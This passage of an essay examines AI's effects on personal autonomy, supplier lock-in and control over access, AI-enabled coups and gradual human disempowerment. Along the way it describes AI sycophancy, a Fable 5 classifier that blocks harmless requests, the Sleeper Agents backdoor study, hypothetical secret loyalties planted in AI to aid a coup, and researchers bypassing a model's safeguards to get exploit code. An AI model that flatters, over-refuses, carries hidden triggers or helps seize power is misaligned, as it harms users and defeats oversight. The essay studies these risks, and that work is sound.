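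It also matters why a large number of claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little weight, that a longer list might be more likely to include the point a person cares about, or that people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two explanations, people are responding to reasons, and if the reasons are true their autonomy is intact. In the third, they are responding mostly to the length of the list rather than the reasons in it. The data can't show which explanation is correct. However, AI's effect retained at least as large a share of its initial size as the humans' effect did, whereas it should have faded faster if people had simply been too overwhelmed to think.

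People do weigh reasons to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad. Perhaps people can judge whether a justification makes sense but not whether a statistic is true. If so, the analyst's autonomy is safest when she can see the reasoning, check the facts and take her time, and when she knows whether the model is meant to inform or persuade her.

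### Glad a year later

Suppose the analyst doesn't want arguments. She describes her situation, asks the model to decide, and takes the job because that was its answer. A year later she is glad she did. It is hard to say whether the model undermined her autonomy.

Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the decision fitted her values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing preferences. They treat regret as a sign of a poor fit, but her gladness is only weak evidence of a good one. She might have been just as glad if she had stayed, since people tend to make the best of what they choose. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs were satisfied too. And a year among ambitious colleagues may have made her more ambitious, in which case she is judging the decision by standards it helped create.

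That last point isn't an objection to the model alone, because choices people make without help also change them. New parents often come to care about things that used to bore them. But the point does suggest a problem with the idea of authentic values. Before she had to choose, the analyst may have had no settled view about her career and her father for the decision to fit or violate.

A better test is whether the model would have answered differently if she had said that she couldn't bear to be far from her father. If so, her own priorities shaped the outcome even though she left the last step to the model. If the model recommends the better-paid job to everyone, its advice suited her only by luck. Two people could therefore receive the same advice and have equally happy years, even though only one of them acted autonomously.

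### Choosing to delegate

Some people would say that the analyst acted autonomously in either case, because she chose to delegate. Nobody has time to think through everything. Investors hire fund managers, and patients tell surgeons to do what they think best. If she knows that she dithers and that she lost her last job offer by waiting too long, she has good reason to hand over the decision. A model that prompted her to explore her feelings instead would override that choice.

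Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They worry about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards. A patient who defers to a surgeon relies on her training and her professional duty to act in his interest. The analyst knows much less about what shaped the model's advice.

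Consent also means less from someone in distress. About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential for distortion was more common in them. (In an emergency, the researchers put the person's immediate safety ahead of her autonomy.)

Another limit is that delegating decisions remains a person's choice only while she could realistically take them back. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be free to sell himself into slavery, because that one choice would end all the others. Asking a model about one job is very different, since the analyst can ignore the model next time. Some Claude users, however, asked whether to shower or eat first. Each request was harmless, but a person who makes hundreds of them may lose confidence in her ability to decide without help.

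Sycophancy creates a problem for the argument, because delegating a decision only makes sense if it draws on some judgment other than the analyst's own. If her wording shows that she wants to leave, and the model's advice to leave is based on that, she has got her first impulse back instead of delegating the decision. She now trusts that impulse more because it looks like a second opinion.

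## How dependence gives power to those who control AI

AI suppliers gain power when their customers can't easily leave. A company that has spent two years building its work around a rented model can't drop it as easily as someone who asks a model whether to shower or eat first. Switching to another supplier's system is expensive, and there are few other suppliers because leading models cost so much to build. The supplier can then change its prices, its terms or who has access without losing many customers.

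### Why few companies build leading models

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. Suppose development costs $1 billion. A company with 50 million customers needs to recover $20 from each. A newcomer with an equally good model and one million customers needs $1,000 from each, so it must charge far more or lose money for years.

The computers are a large part of that cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines had doubled every year since 2019. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the data, up from 40% in 2019, and about 75% of it was in the United States. The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

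Even leading developers depend on others for computing power. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sells the rival Grok models, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly on condition that the two spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers.

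Cloud computing also shows how rarely customers may switch providers in a concentrated market. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. Low switching can also reflect satisfaction, but the authority found technical and commercial barriers to leaving.

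OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX compete to sell capable models, and a customer can try a second one in an afternoon. A supplier's power over a particular customer depends on how much money and work it would take that customer to switch, and market share is a poor guide to that.

### What it costs to leave

A firm can easily try another model, but may find it hard to move its work there. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what programmers may have tied to one provider: prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. The analyst's firm would have similar ties. Its report templates produce good results with one model, its staff know which mistakes that model tends to make, and its compliance department has approved only that supplier.

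Suppose that replacing all this would cost the firm $600,000, that an equally good rival charges what the current supplier now charges, and that the firm plans over 12 months. If the supplier raises its price by $40,000 a month, staying costs an extra $480,000 over the year, which is less than the cost of leaving. At $60,000 a month, staying costs an extra $720,000, so the firm should go. The break-even point is

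extra charge per month = cost of leaving ÷ months in the planning period

or $50,000. The table shows how it changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Cost of leaving | Planning period | Largest extra charge per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600,000 | 12 months | $50,000 |
| Firm plans two years ahead | $600,000 | 24 months | $25,000 |
| Rival pays half the cost of moving | $300,000 | 12 months | $25,000 |
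| Firm has kept its work portable | $120,000 | 12 months | $10,000 |

A firm that looks only at this year's budget is therefore easier to overcharge than one that looks further ahead. The supplier may still choose not to raise its price, especially if it must charge everyone the same and wants to attract uncommitted customers.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer (2007) discuss another reason why customers may not lose overall. Suppliers that expect to profit from customers who can't leave compete to sign them up with early discounts. In the example, a supplier might give the firm $600,000 in discounts in its first year and recover the money in its second. The firm's total bill would be no higher, but the supplier would now decide what the firm pays.

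A supplier can use the same leeway to worsen other terms. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurt its relations with customers. A firm that would pay $20,000 a month to avoid such a rule still has no reason to leave if moving costs $600,000.

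The calculation also holds only if the firm uses some AI supplier. If its staff have forgotten how to write reports, or never learned, going back to working without AI could cost far more than $600,000 and take years. The lost skills matter much more if all the suppliers raise their prices or become unavailable than they do while several compete for the firm's business.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, became popular partly because it let them choose among models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra.

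OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that it became more accountable for how customers used its models as the models became more capable. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard industry practice.

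Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). But he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". The same day, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, though without some of Cursor's built-in features.

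When the deadline came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI did not explain its change of mind, according to Clubic. One guess is that the company wanted the revenue from a popular tool before its stock market listing.

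So the cutoff never took effect. Competition limited the damage the cutoff could have done and may have helped prevent it. But Cursor was in a much stronger position than most customers. It sent little of its traffic to OpenAI, it had a rich owner, and it already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had released jointly with SpaceX. The analyst's firm has none of these advantages.

How much notice a provider gives also matters. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, the most its contract allowed. A firm that needed four months to move its work would have had no working system for about six weeks. Regulation may not help such a firm much. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider ends the service.

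OpenAI also sells a coding tool, Codex, which competes with Cursor. The research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI's stated reasons may have been sincere, and its past disputes with Musk's companies make them plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much the commercial advantage influenced its decision.

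OpenAI has also been subject to such a decision. AI Central describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access too. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, so a company that builds its business on Claude has to avoid competing with Anthropic.

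### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also use a supplier to cut off people's access to AI. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models off for everyone.

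The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was losing business, but it says government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

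The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and some of its own computing power for tests and research.

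Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most customers could switch to a slightly worse one. These models were less help to any customer who had built a product on Fable 5's extra ability in its first three days. The episode was short, but it shows how quickly all of a tool's users can lose it when one company runs it. Anthropic put the number of Fable 5's users at hundreds of millions. Many of them live in other countries and have no vote in the government that made the decision.

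Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how the government made it. The letter the company received contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Power that protects the public

Some control over access is desirable. A model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software would be dangerous in the hands of someone with a grudge. Open access to every model would spread control more widely, but it would also expose the public to harm from anyone who misused one.

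AI suppliers need discretion to stop an attacker, but they can also use it against a competitor or a critic. Supporters of non-domination therefore care about what limits suppliers' power as well as how suppliers behave. A pharmacist controls access to dangerous drugs, but the law determines who may have them, and she can lose her licence for breaking it. She can't refuse a customer antibiotics just because his employer once sued her. AI suppliers make similar decisions under rules that they mostly write themselves.

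Anthropic, for example, deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, because this made it less likely that a harmful one would get through. That trade-off is reasonable for the public as a whole, but it may block a security researcher's legitimate work, and Anthropic, which chose it, doesn't bear all the consequences.

Published rules would help. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score methods of bypassing safeguards. The draft scores each method on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. With such a scale, a government would have to explain why it had recalled one model over a low-scoring method while leaving similar models on sale. But the companies are drafting the scale themselves, and it will restrain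 them only if someone else can enforce it.

A law could go further and require suppliers to give long notice, explain their refusals and serve competitors on the same terms as other customers. It would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, which a supplier could abuse by calling a commercial decision a safety measure. An independent body would have to hear appeals, and it would need technical staff and access to confidential evidence to judge whether the claimed danger was real.

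### How many people a ruler needs

A company's power over its customers does not give it the military force to take power over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could connect these two kinds of power, because it could let a small group seize power with far less help than such groups have needed in the past.

Nobody seizes or keeps control of a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the electricity on. Each of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do these jobs, he would need only the people who control the systems.

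Suppose, for illustration, that each participant in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret (0.99^1,000), while one that needs 20 people has about an 82% chance. In reality, people's decisions aren't independent. Soldiers often wait to see what other soldiers do, so a few refusals could make either plot collapse.

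Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. An official could deploy systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems that appear to serve their owners would help the plotters during a coup. Or a group could have exclusive access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as planning, weapons design and cyberattacks.

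Much of this would require more capable systems than today's. Occupying a capital without soldiers would require large numbers of machines that can move, fight and recover from surprises. Governing without officials would require AI that does their work reliably for months, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To be useful, an AI with a secret loyalty would have to recognise when to act on it in circumstances its designer had not foreseen, and keep it hidden until then.

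Other parts already exist in a weaker form. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the result shows that developers can't assume training will reveal what somebody has hidden. Exclusive access also exists, since Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. They use it to defend computer systems, and nothing suggests that any of them is plotting a coup.

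A government may also need the cooperation of its current AI suppliers. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse, as a general can, but the label kept the Defense Department and its partners from using its products.

Competition protects customers, because they can leave a supplier that treats them badly, but it also lets a government replace a supplier that refuses an improper request, as long as one rival is willing. A sole supplier with firm principles could block the request, but a monopoly would be the most dangerous arrangement if the supplier lacked those principles. This is a reason to set some limits by law rather than leave them to each company.

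Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties. They also propose sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no single office has them all. Sharing can make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, because giving the same system to a legislature, a court and an auditor adds three places from which someone could steal it. That risk may be worth taking to make sure that the president's staff are not the only people who have the system.

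A sudden seizure of power isn't the only danger, because workers and citizens could also lose their leverage gradually and without any plot.

### What limits the suppliers' power

The best protection against losing access is a copy that nobody else can switch off. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. That gap matters little for the analyst's reports, but it could be dangerous for a hospital facing attackers who use the newest model.

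Open models may lag further behind in real work than their average lag on benchmarks suggests, because real tasks are less tidy than tests. The firm would also have to rent or buy computers, move its templates and hire people to maintain the system, so the $600,000 would not disappear. The supply of open models also depends on a few well-funded developers, who can stop publishing them. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models each month.

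Falling prices help customers too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. But people who always want the newest model, or who use more AI as it gets cheaper, may see their bills rise.

Low prices also don't remove the power that comes from switching costs. Suppose other suppliers charge $100,000 a month, and switching would cost the firm the equivalent of another $50,000 a month. The firm's current supplier can then charge up to $150,000 before losing it. If competition for new customers brings the price down to $40,000, that limit falls to $90,000. The firm is much better off, but its supplier can still charge it $50,000 a month more than competitors would.

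Portability deals with this more directly. The firm could store its templates in a form that several models can use, keep a set of test reports for comparing the models, and send some of its work to a second supplier. Suppose this costs $10,000 a month and reduces the cost of leaving to $120,000. The largest possible overcharge then falls from $50,000 to $10,000 a month. Including the cost of staying portable, the firm loses at most $20,000 a month, so portability is sure to save money if the supplier would otherwise have overcharged it by more than that. AI may make portability cheaper, since a coding model can rewrite templates for a rival's system, though someone would still have to check the results.

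Outside auditors could check things customers can't see for themselves, such as whether a supplier treats competitors fairly, applies its safety rules consistently or has built a hidden preference into a model. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which shows that outsiders can study a developer's internal work in some depth. But an auditor has limited independence if the company can decline to invite it back, and an audit doesn't restrain the company unless a bad result has consequences.

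### Why cheap access does not spread control

Imagine that one family runs a free ferry across a river. Everyone in the valley uses it to get to work, and over the years the other boats rot. The poorest villager can cross as often as the richest, but the family chooses the timetable, decides what people may carry and can turn anyone away. Making the ferry free spread its benefits without giving the villagers any say in how it runs, and may have sped up the loss of the other boats.

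AI tools can have the same effect. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but none of them could keep it running when the order came. A lower price would have made the order more powerful by bringing in more users. A person with access can use a system on somebody else's terms, but she needs some influence over those terms to have control.

A firm that can easily leave its supplier has some of that influence, because the supplier must take its wishes into account. Citizens have some if a law limits the supplier and they can change that law. A firm that runs an open-weight model has the most direct influence, since nobody can raise the model's price or withdraw it. But even that firm doesn't decide what the next model will be able to do, or whether its developer will publish it.

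## How society could gradually stop needing people

Customers and citizens also have power when others depend on them. A bank that needs analysts has to offer terms they will accept, and a government that needs taxes and soldiers has to keep enough people willing to provide them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people owe much of their influence to being needed, and that AI could end this without a coup, a hostile machine or a sudden leap in technology. They make six claims:

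1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
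4. Some systems already reward outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all go wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

People have explicit influence over a café as customers, because they can go elsewhere if they don't like its coffee. They also have implicit influence, because the café can't make coffee without baristas. It has to pay them, and they spend their wages on what they want from other businesses. This happens without anyone voting for it. A dictator's need for obedient soldiers limits him in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

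### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People mostly earn money by working, then influence what the economy produces by spending it. If AI does the work, they lose their wages and therefore most of that influence.

Society could gradually stop needing people even if nobody wants that result. Suppose the junior analyst's firm has a person approve every investment, while a rival lets a model decide alone. As long as the model makes costly mistakes, the approvals are worth paying for. Once the model decides better and faster than people do, clients move their money to the rival, and her firm must also drop the approvals or shrink. Firms can also save money by replacing people. Training an analyst takes years, but a firm can copy a trained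 model for the price of the computing power. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following wage and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI.

Human skills may decline before the technology is ready to replace them. A firm that expects a model to do analysts' work in five years has little reason to spend three years training an analyst, and students have little reason to enter the profession. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If the model turns out worse than expected, the firm may have to use it anyway, because too few good analysts are left.

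So far, cultural ideas have survived only if people held them and passed them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that create, spread and respond to ideas could remove that limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but the pattern had spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Culture could also drift through ordinary work if human–AI teams outcompete people working alone and express different values from them, as Sharma and colleagues suggest.

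States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A government that taxed AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and police its streets, would have less reason to do either. Automated police could not refuse an order, and might detect a protest before it began. Elections could continue while AI systems wrote laws too complex for voters, or even politicians, to understand.

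Fear of other countries adds to the pressure to delegate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command strategy that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy. Commanders still make the decisions. But an army whose officers read every report themselves would be slower, and few generals would accept that if the enemy had delegated the reading to AI.

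### Whether one system can correct another

If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make citizens depend on a government that used to depend on them for money. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares such answers to a shell game, in which a pea moves from cup to cup, because each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on a system that is also losing its need for people.

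Companies can also use their wealth to weaken the governments that regulate them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. An AI company with fewer human workers would have fewer people inside it to object to such efforts.

These connections can also help people. Voters who still control their government can make companies share their profits, and people with money can pay for journalism that keeps the government honest. Kulveit and colleagues say the connections have no built-in tendency to protect people, but this does not show that they tend to cause harm. The decline reinforces itself only if people lose influence in one area faster than they can regain it by using their influence in the others.

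### Richer but less powerful

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital, such as shares and land. Everyone earns the same wage, but the richest tenth of the population owns 70% of the capital. The other nine tenths receive 66, made up of 54 in wages and 12 from capital.

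AI then triples the economy's income to 300 and eliminates wages. If ownership stays the same, the nine tenths receive 90. They are more than a third richer, but their share of total income has fallen from 66% to 30%. This is relative disempowerment, and it would be easy to miss because GDP and most people's incomes would have risen.

Now suppose demand from data centres raises the price of land and energy until everything these people buy costs twice as much. Their income of 90 buys only what 45 bought before, so they are poorer than they were without AI. If prices keep rising until they can't afford food or heating, their disempowerment is absolute, even though the economy is three times as large.

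### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people largely because it pays. An educated population produces more tax revenue, and well-treated engineers produce more profit. If AI produced the revenue instead, they argue, that reason for building schools or paying good salaries would disappear.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil needs enough people to get the oil to port, and can neglect the rest. They expect AI to be worse because it won't run out, which gives governments less reason to prepare for life without it, and because it could replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

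Oil states differ widely, though. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support by building a welfare state.

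Norway has done better still. It was a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. The lesson for AI is that institutions can survive when a country's money no longer comes from people's work, if they are already strong.

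The comparison with oil is also weaker because an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, while a country that owns an oilfield can live on it for decades without inventing anything. If competition drives AI prices down, much of the benefit goes to the businesses and people who use AI, as with electricity. That would leave less profit for a government to live on, although workers would not regain the wages they had lost.

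In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an improbable but very bad outcome. Carvalho says AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Whether people mattered because of their work

Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people's labour but gave them almost nothing, because the law and the threat of violence stopped them from leaving.

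Pensioners show that people can also have influence without working. In many democracies they receive a large share of public spending because they vote, the law entitles them to their pensions, and their children would object if the payments stopped. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, and that they won their legal rights while they were working. That is true, but Norway's citizens have kept their rights for decades even though their government relies much less on their taxes.

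Institutions serve people partly because they need their labour, but rights, law and organisation also matter a great deal. It is harder to know how long these would last if nobody needed the people they protect. The examples of pensioners and Norwegians can't settle this, because both groups live in societies that human workers still run.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a more precise account of when leverage runs out. The model describes two parties, humanity and AI, that divide a stock of resources. If AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it. Suppose those people don't care what happens to everyone else. They will accept a division that leaves everyone else better off than before AI only if

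x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of resources that everyone else needs to live as well as before AI. The independence of AI, θ, runs from 0 to 1, so 1 − θ is the fraction of output that its owners would lose if everyone else stopped cooperating. The last term, γ, is the damage that everyone else could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources.

In Mohseni's formula, AI that makes people's resources five times as productive reduces x to a fifth, or 0.2. If the owners would lose 30% of their output without other people's cooperation, a good deal is possible, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If they would lose only 10%, a good deal is possible only if people could also do damage worth more than another 10%, perhaps through sabotage or the courts. Doing that much damage gets harder as AI improves, because a strike that costs $1 billion seriously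 threatens a company that makes $10 billion but not one that makes $1 trillion.

People may also fail to get a good deal even when one is possible. Owners who are much better at bargaining may pay them just enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply the same work, they undercut each other until none of them gains anything. Electricians in one town have little leverage over a data centre that can hire from the next town, but they have much more if the electricians in both towns form a union. The model therefore suggests that organising matters, as long as people can still withhold something owners need.

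Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If AI keeps creating new work that only people can do, as earlier technologies did, θ might never get close to 1.

### Owners, voters and AI representatives

Some people might keep control even if most lost their leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this is much more likely than everyone being disempowered. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the companies, and AI can invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among cheap copies would keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which films and ideas succeeded, even if AI produced them all.

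According to the notes, it is especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies could lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. These leaders are few enough to coordinate and have strong reasons to do so. Scenarios in which AI works as intended and everyone still loses power therefore seem about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

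In the discussion under the notes, Kulveit replied that ownership on paper may not bring control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but while its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, today he has almost no say in the matter. Similarly, an AI system in a ministry might serve the institution while the minister signs whatever it produces. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power in a way that was closer to a violent takeover than a smooth and subtle process. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and beheaded him, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

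Who is right matters much more to the owners than to everyone else. If the critics are right, a few people keep control of an economy that no longer needs the rest, and the analyst has no more leverage over those few than over a machine. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and regards the gradual concentration of power as a real danger that can arise without anyone plotting it.

One proposal is to give everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that could keep up with automated government. Such a system could tell the analyst that a new law harms her, explain why, and find a million other people with the same complaint. This would help her a great deal while votes and strikes still work. But it would not give her anything a government needs, so if elections became a formality, the system could only help her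 express her complaint better.

The notes also suggest using taxes on AI to give everyone an investment fund and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without relying on the government to pay it each year. They would still need the government to respect their ownership, and anyone who lost their savings in a world without jobs couldn't recover by going back to work.

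Critics are optimistic partly because the change would be slow. If people lose influence over decades, they can watch it happen and respond with better information and help from better AI. But Mohseni's model suggests a reason not to wait, because promises reflect each side's bargaining power at the time they are made. Workers who can still shut down the economy could win a constitutional right to a share of AI profits, while their grandchildren, without that power, might have to ask for a share as a favour.

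### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these scenarios leave out politics. He objects that the feedback in them only makes things worse, while people look on. In reality, people form opinions about a technology, organise, and change how it develops. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. AI now also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

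Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be uniform. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies, so the same technology could have different effects in each. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists. If that upheaval led to strict limits on AI, the predicted future would never arrive.

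This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power for decades, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any unrest. Differences between countries may not last if those that automate faster become richer and better armed.

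Whether resistance works probably depends largely on when it happens. People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need their work, which is also when AI has harmed them least. By the time the harm is obvious enough to bring millions of people into the streets, an automated economy could keep running without them.

### Where tools end and replacement begins

Although Kulveit and colleagues write about incremental progress, much of their argument depends on AI replacing people rather than assisting them. Suppose 100 analysts produce all of a firm's reports, and AI tools then let 50 of them do the same work. The reports still stop if those 50 go on strike, so each has twice as much leverage as before, while the 50 who lost their jobs have none. If the firm later adopts a model that can write and check the reports by itself, analysts can no longer stop the reports by striking.

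For this argument, a tool becomes a replacement when the institution could carry on even if everyone involved refused to cooperate. The change may be hard to see from outside, because a firm might keep a few analysts to sign its reports. It will also probably happen at different times in different jobs. A government that automated its police before its hospitals would still need nurses, but would have less to fear if they protested.

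Wages may not fall early enough to warn people that this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first because people become more productive at the tasks they still do, then collapse before AI can do everything. A decade of rising pay would therefore be consistent with either a good outcome or a very bad one.

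Most work still appears to need people, even at Anthropic, where METR found human researchers in control. Today's tools can still change who has leverage by making some workers more valuable and others unnecessary, but they can't yet run an economy without human workers.

### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular culture that people create, and AI's role in writing laws. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. The figures below give starting points for some of these measures.

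| Sign | Figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
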